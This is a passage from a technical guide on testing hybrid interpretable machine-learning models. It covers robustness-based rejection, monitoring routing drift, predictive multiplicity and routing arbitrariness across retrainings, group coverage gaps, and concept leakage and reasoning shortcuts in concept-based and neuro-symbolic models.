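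The combined method ranks the predictions by each approach's score and takes a weighted average of the ranks, with the weight chosen on the training data. For naive Bayes, combining the global score with an uncertainty score gave a larger area than either score alone on 8 of the 14 datasets. Using the local score instead, the combination beat both scores on 4. For generative forests, the combination beat both on only 2, because on the other 12 the method put all the weight on one score. On 3 of those 12, that was the worse score.

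The gains can be small. In the earlier breast cancer result, the areas were 0.9968 for uncertainty, 0.9961 for robustness and 0.9978 for the combination. Detavernier and De Bock point out that the area doesn't show a larger benefit at a rejection rate of 10%, where the combination left fewer than half as many errors as uncertainty did. But the test set had only about 270 patients, so that improvement of just over one percentage point is a difference of about three patients.

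The newest study tempers the case for robustness further. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, tried three ways of measuring the size of a change to the local probabilities, on 11 datasets. The table shows the best average area for each kind of score:

| Kind of score | Naive Bayes | Generative forests |
|---|---|---|
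| Robustness | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| Uncertainty from several retrained models | 0.882 | 0.877 |
| Uncertainty from one model's probabilities | 0.879 | 0.842 |

Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best score because the differences are small and the order depends on the model and the rejection rate. The gap is clearest when they kept only a tenth of the predictions. For the tenth in which a generative forest was most confident, accuracy averaged 81%, lower than when they kept nine tenths. For the most robust tenth, it averaged about 90%. Retrained models did just as well, but robustness scores need no retraining, which is an advantage if the developer has only one trained model.

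All of these tests used ordinary classifiers without a router, so they don't show how well robustness scores would rank a hybrid's predictions. The global formula is easy to apply to a rule if the rule is treated as a single feature value. In the invented counts for COMPAS, the third rule was right for 420 of 600 training records and the second for 28 of 40, so both have a confidence of 0.70. With 4,920 training records in all, $\Delta$ is $240/4{,}920 = 0.049$ for the third rule and $16/4{,}920 = 0.003$ for the second. Overturning the third rule's label would take about fourteen times as much error in the learned distribution as overturning the second's.

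The same calculation cannot be done for many black boxes, including ordinary random forests and XGBoost, because they estimate the probability of each class without modelling how common the inputs are. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, De Bock and Lassance (2026) extend the approach to these models and use it to choose a classifier for each input. This is close to routing, but the choice is among classifiers rather than between a readable rule and a black box.

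### Splitting a change in error

When the population changes, a hybrid's error rate can rise because more cases take the worse route or because a component makes more errors on the cases it receives. Write $C$, $e_s$ and $e_c$ for transparency and the two error rates before the change, and $C'$, $e_s'$ and $e_c'$ for the values afterwards. Then

$$
e' - e = \underbrace{(C'-C)(e_s-e_c)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{C'(e_s'-e_s)+(1-C')(e_c'-e_c)}_{\text{within components}}.
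$$

In the earlier example, Model A's transparency fell from 70% to 50% while its components kept their error rates of 5% and 25%. The routing part is $(-0.20)\times(-0.20) = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points, which is the whole rise in overall error from 11% to 15%. The black box is performing as before, so there is little reason to retrain it on recent data. New rules for the cases that no longer match any would address the cause. In Model B, both components have an error rate of 11%, so the routing part is always zero and any rise in overall error must come from within a component.

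Suppose Model A's error rates also rise, to 8% for the rules and 27% for the black box. Overall error is then 17.5%. The routing part is still 4 points, and the components account for the other $0.5\times3+0.5\times2 = 2.5$. Calculating the routing part with the new error rates instead gives 3.8 points and leaves 2.7 for the components. Neither version is more correct, so a report should state which one it uses.

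The error rate of the interpretable component can rise when more cases fall under its less accurate rules, even if every rule is as accurate as before. Suppose Model A has five rules that handle 140 test cases each and make 1, 3, 5, 9 and 17 errors. If the last rule's share of covered cases doubles to 40% and the others shrink equally, the component's error rate rises from 5% to 6.8%. The evaluator can separate this effect from changes in the rules' accuracy by applying the same formula to the individual rules.

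The split does not show whether the router still sends the right cases to the right component. If the router starts to leave hard cases with the rules, the rules' error rate rises, and the formula counts this as a change within a component. An evaluator can detect the routing problem only by running both components on the same new cases. Mitra and colleagues did this for their image classifiers and found two different failures. On a task with ten classes, the large classifier was still right 84% of the time under mild noise and the small one 67%, so passing the right photographs to the large one would still have helped. But noise roughly halved their measure of routing quality, from 0.69 to 0.35. On a task with 100 classes, severe noise pushed both classifiers below 10% accuracy, so even perfect routing could not have made the system accurate.

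### Unfamiliar inputs and what to monitor

A rule's output doesn't show whether a case is unlike anything in the training data. The third COMPAS rule covers anyone aged 30 or over with one to three prior crimes. It would apply with the same confidence of 0.70 to a 95-year-old, or to someone whose convictions come from a country with different laws. Rules restrict few features and often set only a minimum or a maximum, so they cover cases far outside the range of the training records.

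The distance to a route flip also doesn't show whether the rule has ever been tested on similar people. By age alone, the 95-year-old is further from the deferred region than the 45-year-old and so looks more stable, but a large distance shows only that a small error won't change the route.

Data processing mistakes can have the same effect on a large scale. If a system starts to record incomes in cents instead of dollars, a rule for incomes above 50,000 will cover almost everyone. Transparency then goes up, which looks like an improvement, so an unexplained rise deserves as much attention as a fall.

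Several useful signals don't depend on true outcomes, which in the COMPAS task take two years to arrive:

| What to track | True outcomes needed? | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and each rule's share of cases | No | A different population or a different way of recording |
| Feature ranges and missing values among each rule's cases | No | A rule is covering people unlike those in its training data |
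| Disagreement between the rule and the black box on covered cases | No | At least one component no longer fits the data |
| Error rate and calibration of each component | Yes | A component has become less reliable |

Transparency is the easiest of these to track. With 200 new cases, a measured transparency of 50% has a margin of about ±7 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 70%. Multiplying the change in transparency by the old gap between the components' error rates gives an early estimate of the routing part. The third row requires running the black box in the background on covered cases. If disagreement rises from 3% to 9%, the cases where the components disagree are the first to investigate, although disagreement alone does not show which component is wrong.

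The component behind the router can change while the population stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, consider human experts whose reliability varies over time, for example because of fatigue, and let the router use each expert's recent results. The same can happen in a hybrid when an outside supplier updates the black box. A router with fixed rules will keep sending the black box the same cases however its accuracy changes, so transparency will stay the same. The developer should therefore log the black box's version and repeat the tests on deferred cases after every update.

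Organisations often obtain outcomes only for cases decided by the rules, or only for those passed to the black box. For example, a lender whose staff recheck every application passed to the black box will notice when the black box gets worse, but may never recheck the rules' decisions. Regularly checking a random sample of those decisions provides the missing outcomes. With a sample of 100 cases, a rise in the rules' error rate from 5% to 15% would usually be visible, but a rise to 8% would not.

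## Testing whether retraining changes the route or the prediction

Developers retrain models regularly, for example when new data arrive. A retrained hybrid can match the old one in accuracy and transparency and still give a particular person a different label, or send them to the other component. This can happen even if the person's record and the population stay the same.

It happens because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. Researchers call the set of all models whose error is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's error the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. When models in this set give different predictions for the same person, the task has predictive multiplicity. The models are too close in accuracy to give the developer a good reason to choose one over another, but some people's labels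 depend on the choice.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The two standard measures come from Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both compare a baseline model $h_0$, usually the one with the lowest training error, with the set $S_\epsilon$ of models whose error is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Ambiguity is the share of cases that get a different label from at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if the developer switched to a single one of them:

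$$
\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\}, \qquad
\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\}.
$$

They give an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. Each of the four combinations of features has 25 cases, and the true label is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier can get at most three of the combinations right, and it can do so in four ways, each wrong on a different combination. Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. No case gets the same label from all four, so ambiguity is 100%.

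Marx and colleagues considered all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best on a version of COMPAS, and found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight datasets about re-offending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed between groups in predictions of violent re-offending, at 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

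With two classes, two models can disagree about a label only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed $\epsilon$ plus twice the baseline's error rate. For a baseline with an error rate of 11% and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of one percentage point, the limit is 23%.

An evaluator can apply the same two measures to a hybrid's routes, but this limit no longer holds, because two hybrids that never make a mistake can still cover different people. Ferry and colleagues drew an example of four predictors that are identical except for the regions they cover. Transparency still limits how much the routes can differ. If two hybrids each cover a share $C$ of cases, their routes differ for at most $2\min(C, 1-C)$ of all cases, which is 60% at a transparency of 70% and 10% at 95%.

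Ambiguity treats a person whose label changes in one model out of a thousand like a person whose label is a coin toss. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use self-consistency, the probability that two retrained models give a person the same label. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict one class and $B_1$ the other, the estimate is

$$
\text{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.
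$$

Self-consistency runs from about 0.5, when the models' predictions for a person are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. With 101 random forests trained on resampled COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The black box in the COMPAS hybrid is also a random forest, so a label from the hybrid's deferred region may depend heavily on the training run.

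The predicted probability can also change when the label stays the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends ambiguity to such cases by counting a person as ambiguous if some competing model changes their estimated risk by at least a chosen amount $\delta$. This definition suits hybrids because switching components usually changes the stated confidence.

### Transparency across reruns

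Some hybrid methods reach different levels of transparency when a developer runs them twice with the same settings. Hybrid Rule Set and Companion Rule List both search for rules by randomly changing a candidate and keeping the changes that improve it, so the result depends on the random seed.

Ferry and colleagues reran Hybrid Rule Set with 20 values of $\beta$, the penalty on deferral. A higher penalty should give higher transparency, but the reruns varied so much that the relationship was barely visible. On Adult Income, transparency also jumped from 0 to 0.5 at a penalty of about 0.01, so a developer who wants a transparency of 0.25 has no obvious penalty to set.

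Ten runs of Companion Rule List, each with a different seed, offered several levels of transparency, but the levels differed between runs. On COMPAS, a user who wanted a transparency of at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75 in half of the runs. On Adult Income, a user who wanted at least 0.25 would have had to accept 0.5 in half of the runs.

HybridCORELS avoids this problem by making transparency a hard constraint. When its search finds a better-scoring rule list, it keeps the list only if the rules cover at least the required share of the training data. The final lists usually cover just over this minimum, because covering more cases tends to reduce accuracy.

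The constraint sets a minimum share of training cases that the rules must cover, but not which cases. Two rule lists that each cover 70% of the data can route up to 60% of people differently. The minimum also isn't guaranteed to hold in a different population. In the version that starts from a trained black box, a new seed for the black box changes the errors that the search tries to correct, which may change the rules. In the rules-first version, the black box's seed cannot affect any route, but new or resampled training data can.

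### How often retraining changes a person's route

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured this for Hybrid Rule Set, Companion Rule List and both versions of HybridCORELS on the COMPAS, Adult Income and ACS Employment datasets. The black box was always a random forest. They held out a fifth of each dataset for testing and chose ten settings per method to cover a wide range of transparency.

For each setting, they trained one reference model on the full training set and 1,000 more on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample draws as many records as the original contains, with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. This produced 10,010 models per method on each dataset. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest into four bins by training transparency and kept the models whose training accuracy was within 1% of the best in the bin. If the best model in a bin had 70%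 accuracy, the cut-off was 69.3%.

They then calculated each test person's interpretability coverage frequency (ICF), the share of these models in which the rules handle that person. Interpretability coverage arbitrariness (ICA) measures how close this share is to an even split:

$$
\text{ICA}(x) = 1 - 2\,\big|\text{ICF}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|.
$$

If 300 of 1,000 models cover a person, ICF is 0.3 and ICA is $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. ICA is 0 when every model uses the same route and 1 when the models split evenly. Someone covered by 700 of the models would also have an ICA of 0.6, so a report should include ICF to show which route is more common.

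For all four methods, ICA was generally low in the lowest and highest transparency bins and much higher in the two middle bins, between 25% and 75%. The formula for ICA explains part of this pattern. The average ICF over all cases equals the models' average transparency $\bar{C}$, and average ICA is at most $1 - 2|\bar{C} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. That maximum is 0.2 when average transparency is 10% or 90%, and 1 when it is 50%. Evaluators comparing the stability of hybrids with different transparency should therefore divide average ICA by this maximum.

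The wide bins may also inflate ICA. Suppose half of the models in the 25% to 50% bin have a transparency of 30%, the other half have 45%, and the larger covered region always contains the smaller one. Then 15% of people have an ICA of 1, although the models differ only in the transparency the developer asked for. A developer who has already chosen a setting should calculate ICA only from retrainings at that setting.

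Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. Suppose 600 of 1,000 retrainings produce the same model, which covers a certain person, and the other 400 produce distinct models, 200 of which also cover that person. The chance of a readable decision is then 80% and ICA is 0.4. Removing the duplicates leaves 401 models, of which 201 cover the person, and ICA rises to almost 1. Exact duplicates may be rarer than this in practice, but an evaluator who wants the probability of each route should keep them.

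### Gaps between groups

The same study measured whether demographic groups have equal access to readable decisions. Interpretability coverage disparity (ICD) is the highest transparency in any group minus the lowest. If the rules handle 80% of people aged 30 or over and 55% of younger people, ICD is 0.25. Unlike ICA, ICD can be calculated for a single model.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues compared groups by age, gender and race, and found substantial gaps in nearly every experiment. Some gaps were close to 1, meaning the rules handled almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With Hybrid Rule Set on COMPAS, the rules generally handled a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups.

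The gaps were usually largest at intermediate transparency. This pattern was statistically significant in 29 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and attribute, and in 34 with the tolerance raised from 1% to 5%. Again, arithmetic explains part of the pattern. With two groups of equal size and 10% transparency, the gap can't exceed 0.2, because even if all the examples covered by the rules are in one group, they make up only a fifth of it.

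When both versions of HybridCORELS were changed to reject any rule list whose ICD on the training data exceeded 0.05, the gaps on the test data became much smaller and varied less between models. Accuracy fell slightly in some settings and rose in others, and the rule lists became only a little longer. On COMPAS, test accuracy stayed almost the same even with a limit of 0.01 on the gap between men and women.

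The constraint had no clear effect on ICA. This makes sense, because two models can each cover 70% of men and 70% of women and still choose different individuals. Reducing ICA is harder, since ICA depends on a set of models, while a training algorithm produces one at a time. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### Unequal routes and unequal reliability

A gap in routing means one group less often gets a reason it can check or contest, but it doesn't show which group gets more accurate predictions. Suppose Model A has the age gap described above. The table shows two ways the black box's 75 errors could be distributed.

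| Model A | Aged 30 or over | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 |
| Handled by the rules | 480 (80%) | 220 (55%) |
| Errors by the rules | 24 | 11 |
| Black-box errors if its error rate is equal for both groups | 30 of 120 | 45 of 180 |
| Overall error rate | 9% | 14% |
| Black-box errors if it does better on younger people | 45 of 120 | 30 of 180 |
| Overall error rate | 11.5% | 10.3% |

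If each component is equally accurate for both groups, the younger group's error rate is higher by $0.25 \times 20 = 5$ percentage points. If the black box is more accurate for the younger group, that group can have the lower error rate despite the same routing gap. In Model B, whose components are as accurate as each other, the routing gap alone would not make the groups' error rates differ.

The evaluator therefore has to measure error and calibration for each combination of group and route. A routing gap does indicate which group a fault would affect more. Here, an overconfident black box would affect 45% of younger people and 20% of older people.

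Evidence is mixed on whether equal routing makes outcomes fairer. Jabbar Zare and colleagues found that their constraint often reduced the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model identified. For the version of HybridCORELS that starts from a black box, tightening the limit on ICD from 0.25 to 0.05 cut the gap between men and women from about 0.25 to 0.18 in the highest-transparency bin on COMPAS. The gap changed little in other settings.

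### Running a retraining test

The test set, the features, the candidate rules and all settings should stay fixed, so that any disagreement comes from training. The evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. Retrain the whole hybrid with new random seeds on the same training data. This measures the randomness of the algorithm alone.
2. Retrain it on bootstrap samples, again with new seeds. This adds the effect of having drawn a different training set.
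3. Check each retrained model's accuracy on validation data, and report how many models fall outside the chosen tolerance.
4. Record the label, route and confidence that each remaining model gives every test case.

The tolerance should reflect how precisely the evaluator can measure accuracy. For Model A and 1,000 validation cases, an evaluator using a tolerance much below one percentage point would reject models because of noise.

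About 100 retrainings are enough for averages over a test set. Cooper and colleagues used 101 and got very similar results on ten different splits of the data. Estimates for individuals need more, because for a person with a true ICF of 0.3, the 95% margin is about ±0.09 with 100 retrainings and ±0.03 with 1,000. The margins for ICA are twice as wide.

Formal guarantees require even more retrainings. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) measures a person's label disagreement as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that predict the positive class. Its bound guarantees that 5,000 retrainings keep the error of this estimate below 0.08 with 95% probability. The required number grows slowly with the number of people, and a guarantee that holds for 1,000 people at once takes just under three times as many models as one for a single person.

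Ambiguity should always be reported with the number of models used to compute it, because adding models can raise it but never lower it. If one retraining in a hundred changes a person's label, 100 retrainings have a 63% chance of revealing this, and 1,000 are almost certain to. Self-consistency and ICF do not tend to grow as models are added.

To report labels and routes together, the evaluator can call a label or route stable if at least 95% of the retrained models agree with the deployed one. For Model A, the result might be:

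| What retraining changes | Cases | Errors by the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither label nor route | 620 | 31 (5%) |
| Route only | 210 | 21 (10%) |
| Label only | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 37 (37%) |

A test of labels alone would flag 170 cases and miss another 210 in which whether the person gets a readable reason depends on the training run. The 31 errors in the top row show that models that agree can all be wrong. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) makes the same point about systems that send only inconsistent predictions to human reviewers.

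The evaluator should also report the range of transparency across retrainings, because a change in transparency forces some routes to change. Suppose retraining Model A lowers its transparency from 70% to 60%, with 15% of cases leaving the covered region and 5% entering it. Routes then differ for 20% of cases. The drop in transparency makes half of these changes unavoidable, and the other half comes from 5% of cases entering the region while another 5% leave it.

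*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a finding that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. This gives a rough benchmark for label changes, which for Model A would be about 11% of cases. The benchmark seems less useful for simple models on noisy data. On COMPAS, the best linear model was wrong about a third of the time, but no competing model with an error rate within a percentage point of its own disagreed with it on more than 17% of cases.

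When a developer replaces a model, the evaluator can measure predictive churn by counting the labels that differ between the old and new versions. An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% could change as few as 1% of labels or as many as 19%. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) found that when models performed almost equally well, the cases they disagreed on often included most of those whose labels changed after an update with new data. A retraining test before deployment can therefore give some warning of which people an update will affect. Their study covered labels, so this still needs to be tested for routes.

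### Whether bootstrap models represent the Rashomon set

Retraining is the most common way to approximate a Rashomon set, according to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), but it can miss most of the set. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 linear models with different penalties on COMPAS and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the 44% and 17% from their exact search. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) compares a complete list of near-optimal small trees with those found by four sampling methods, and concludes that sampling finds "at best a tiny sliver" of the set.

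Retrained models may also fall outside the Rashomon set. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), 81% of the models retrained on Adult Income were within the loosest of four tolerances, compared with fewer than 3% of those retrained on a small dataset of credit applications. Bootstrapping makes retrained models more likely to fall outside the set, because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training records.

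Jabbar Zare and colleagues acknowledge that their models only approximate the Rashomon set. They argue that bootstrapping still recovers much of the part that matters, because the number of distinct models stops growing as they loosen the tolerance. This argument is weak because they trained a fixed number of models. The count has to level off once the tolerance admits all of them, even if retraining missed many good models.

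Bootstrapping estimates how often a person would get each route if the developer retrained the model on a different sample. The Rashomon set shows whether any equally good model would treat the person differently, including models that the training algorithm would almost never produce. Bootstrapping is more useful for predicting what an update will do, while the Rashomon set is more useful to someone who wants to contest a decision.

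A large Rashomon set doesn't always mean severe disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied readable scoring models with data on 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. It found many similarly accurate models with different coefficients, but they agreed about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case. The evaluator therefore has to measure disagreement directly, not infer it from the number of good models.

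Listing every near-optimal hybrid is impossible because the black box alone has too many possible versions, but a targeted search could check whether an equally good hybrid would have sent a particular person to the black box. HybridCORELS already rejects rule lists with too little transparency or too large a gap between groups, and a developer could make it also reject every list that covers that person. If the best remaining hybrid is still within the tolerance, then such a hybrid exists. With the black box fixed, a completed search would show whether the candidate rules can form such a list. This is a possible extension of HybridCORELS, not an established test, and it would be most practical for individual appeals because running it for every test case would be slow.

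## Testing hybrids that work through concepts or symbolic knowledge

The hybrids tested so far send each input either to readable rules or to a black box. Other designs, including concept bottleneck models and neuro-symbolic systems, pass every input through both parts. They have no routing decision to test, so an evaluator has to examine what passes between the parts.

In a concept bottleneck model for detecting melanoma, for example, a network might estimate the probabilities of two concepts, streaks and dots, in a skin image. A simple label predictor, such as a linear model, would then use only these probabilities to estimate the probability of cancer. The neuro-symbolic models discussed here apply logical rules, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", to the concepts a network detects. Knowledge injection needs no concept layer, because the developer builds given rules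 into a network that still predicts the label itself.

How the parts learn affects what can go wrong. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a common method that trains both parts of a concept bottleneck model together by minimizing

$$
\lambda \cdot (\text{concept loss}) + (\text{label loss}).
$$

When $\lambda$ is small, training does little to keep the network's concepts accurate. Developers of neuro-symbolic models often have no concept labels and train on the final labels alone.

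### Concept errors and the final confidence

An evaluator who has concept labels can treat each concept as a separate classifier and calculate its error rate and expected calibration error. The scores need to stay separate, because an average can hide a poor score on an important concept.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had a simulated expert and a language model correct the concepts predicted by a concept bottleneck model. The model classified pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on body parts such as feet and knees. The expert and the language model both answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the accuracy gain that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, which was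 also the concept that most often needed correcting.

Small concept errors also add up. Suppose a label is positive exactly when three concepts are all present, and the network gives each concept a well-calibrated probability of 0.95. If the concept errors are independent, the label's probability is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. A model that rounds each concept to "present" and reports a confidence of 0.99 leaves out the uncertainty in the concepts.

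To keep that doubt, the model can add up the label's probability over every combination of concepts $c$:

$$
P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(y \mid c) \prod_j P(c_j \mid x).
$$

The result depends on the rule as well as the concepts:

| The label is positive if | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| all three concepts are present | 0.857 |
| at least two are present | 0.993 |
| at least one is present | 0.9999 |

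A confidence of 0.99 is therefore suspect under the first rule and about right under the second.

The product in the formula assumes independent errors, but one blurred image can cause errors in several concepts at once. With three concepts, each predicted correctly 95% of the time, the share of cases with all three correct can be anywhere from 85%, if no two errors coincide, to 95%, if they always do. The evaluator should measure this share directly.

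Giving the label predictor the true concepts shows how much of the label error comes from wrongly predicted concepts. In the robot task, this raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, so concept errors accounted for 7.5 of the 15.5 percentage points of error. An ordinary network without concepts scored 88%.

The list of concepts can also be incomplete. When Skirzyński and colleagues listed only six of the ten foot shapes, accuracy with every concept corrected was 85.7%, about two points below the ordinary network's. The model was right on 92% of robots with listed foot shapes and 77% of the others. Calibration checks on the listed concepts cannot detect this problem, because a missing concept has no score.

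### Degraded inputs and probabilistic concepts

The same benchmark includes a robustness test with images of completed Sudoku boards. The model checks 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. If the model misjudges each concept with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, it rejects a valid board with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$. That probability is 24% when $\epsilon$ is 1% and 56% when $\epsilon$ is 3%.

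Reducing the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell made each concept only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The table shows the acceptance rate when each model had to be right on 99% of the boards it accepted.

| Model | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | 4.3% |
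| Standard concept bottleneck | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Probabilistic concepts | 79.5% | 39.6% |

The probabilistic model represents each concept by a normal distribution instead of a single score, so a wide distribution can indicate uncertainty about a blurred image. This gave no advantage here. The two concept models were about equally useful on sharp images, and the probabilistic one lost more usefulness on low-resolution images, although the standard errors there were about 4 and 7 points.

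Correcting the probabilistic model's concepts could also make it less accurate. On the robots with the incomplete concept list, correcting up to three concepts lowered its accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%. A correction replaces what the network extracted from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept the network cannot recognize, those two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction discards image information and adds almost nothing.

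An evaluator can extend the earlier tests of changed inputs by recording every concept before and after each change. If "streaks" changes to "dots" and the label stays at melanoma, the prediction is stable even though the reason for it has changed.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose streaks are equally common in harmless lesions and melanomas, and a model gives these scores for streaks:

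| | Harmless lesion | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks present | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Streaks absent | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Rounding the scores gives the right answer about streaks every time, and the average calibration error is only about half a percentage point. But a flexible label predictor could work out the diagnosis from the small differences between scores, a problem called leakage. A doctor who reads "streaks: present" would then not see the information that determined the prediction.

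Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts cover this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

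They measure leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a true concept $c_i$, its predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ and a label $y$ with entropy $H(y)$, the concepts-task leakage score is

$$
\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).
$$

In the streaks example, the true concept contains no information about the diagnosis and the score determines it completely, so CTL is 1. A second measure, the interconcept leakage score, detects scores that carry too much information about other concepts. It divides the mutual information between two quantities $a$ and $b$ by the geometric mean of their entropies, and then subtracts the result for the true concepts from the result for the predicted scores:

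$$
R(a,b) = \frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - R(c_i,c_j)\big).
$$

To test these scores, they compared pairs of models with almost equal accuracy. As a benchmark they used the intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor, with both tested on the true concepts. A high score means that the model's label predictor depends on something other than the concepts.

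| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| | 2 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Simple 2D shapes | 1 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| | 2 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Simple 3D shapes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

On the 3D shapes, both models had perfect concept and label accuracy, but the second lost 67 points when it received true concepts instead of its own scores. The leakage scores identified the leakier model in all three pairs. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The oracle impurity score was also well above zero even for models that could not leak.

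A CTL of zero does not rule out leakage. The formula compares totals, so a concept score that loses some of the concept's real information about the label and gains as much leaked information would get zero. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-based measure and reports that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. XGBoost was the most reliable classifier in tests that mostly used synthetic data.

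Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler test, which rounds each of the model's concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether the model judges a concept present or absent, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the label predictor relied on the exact scores. A small drop is weaker evidence, because rounding 0.55 to 1 also discards legitimate doubt. When an image-and-text model had labelled the concepts automatically, correcting all of them lowered the standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, and rounding caused a similar drop.

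Developers can prevent much of the leakage by using rounded concepts from the start, an approach that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc bottleneck. But rounding brings back the overconfidence seen in the three-concept example. Developers can avoid both problems by training the label predictor separately on true concepts, then using the formula above to average its output over the concept probabilities. The concept network is then never trained on the labels, so training does not push it to encode extra information about them in its scores.

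Some models are designed to pass extra information to the label predictor. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts direct connections from the input to the label predictor as another source of leakage. Extra information can help when the concepts are poor. With the automatically labelled robot concepts, a model that passes on a vector for each concept instead of a single score was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the standard model. However, the listed concepts no longer fully explain the prediction when the model uses extra information.

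### Reasoning shortcuts

Leakage can occur when every concept is right, but in a reasoning shortcut the model predicts the right labels from wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time. But if a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the same mistake could make it drive at someone.

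*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) formally defines a model as taking a shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model can but its predicted concept probabilities differ from the true ones. More training on the same labels cannot correct this, because the labels do not distinguish the right concepts from the wrong ones.

It is possible to count the potential shortcuts before training. Let $g$ be a true combination of concepts, $\beta(g)$ the label the rules give it, and $\alpha(g)$ the combination the network predicts instead. If the network can learn any mapping $\alpha$, the number of shortcuts is

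$$
\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1,
$$

where the 1 is the correct mapping. With pedestrians and red lights there are four combinations. Three of them mean "stop", and the network can confuse each with any of the three. The fourth means "go" and has no alternative. That makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 1 = 27$ mappings that fit, of which 26 are shortcuts. If every combination had its own label, there would be none.

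In larger tasks, there are too many possible shortcuts to count by hand. A tool called countrss estimates the number by translating the task into a logical formula and approximately counting the solutions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead checks whether the constraints allow exactly one mapping. Both methods analyze only the task, so they show which shortcuts are possible but not whether a particular model has learned one.

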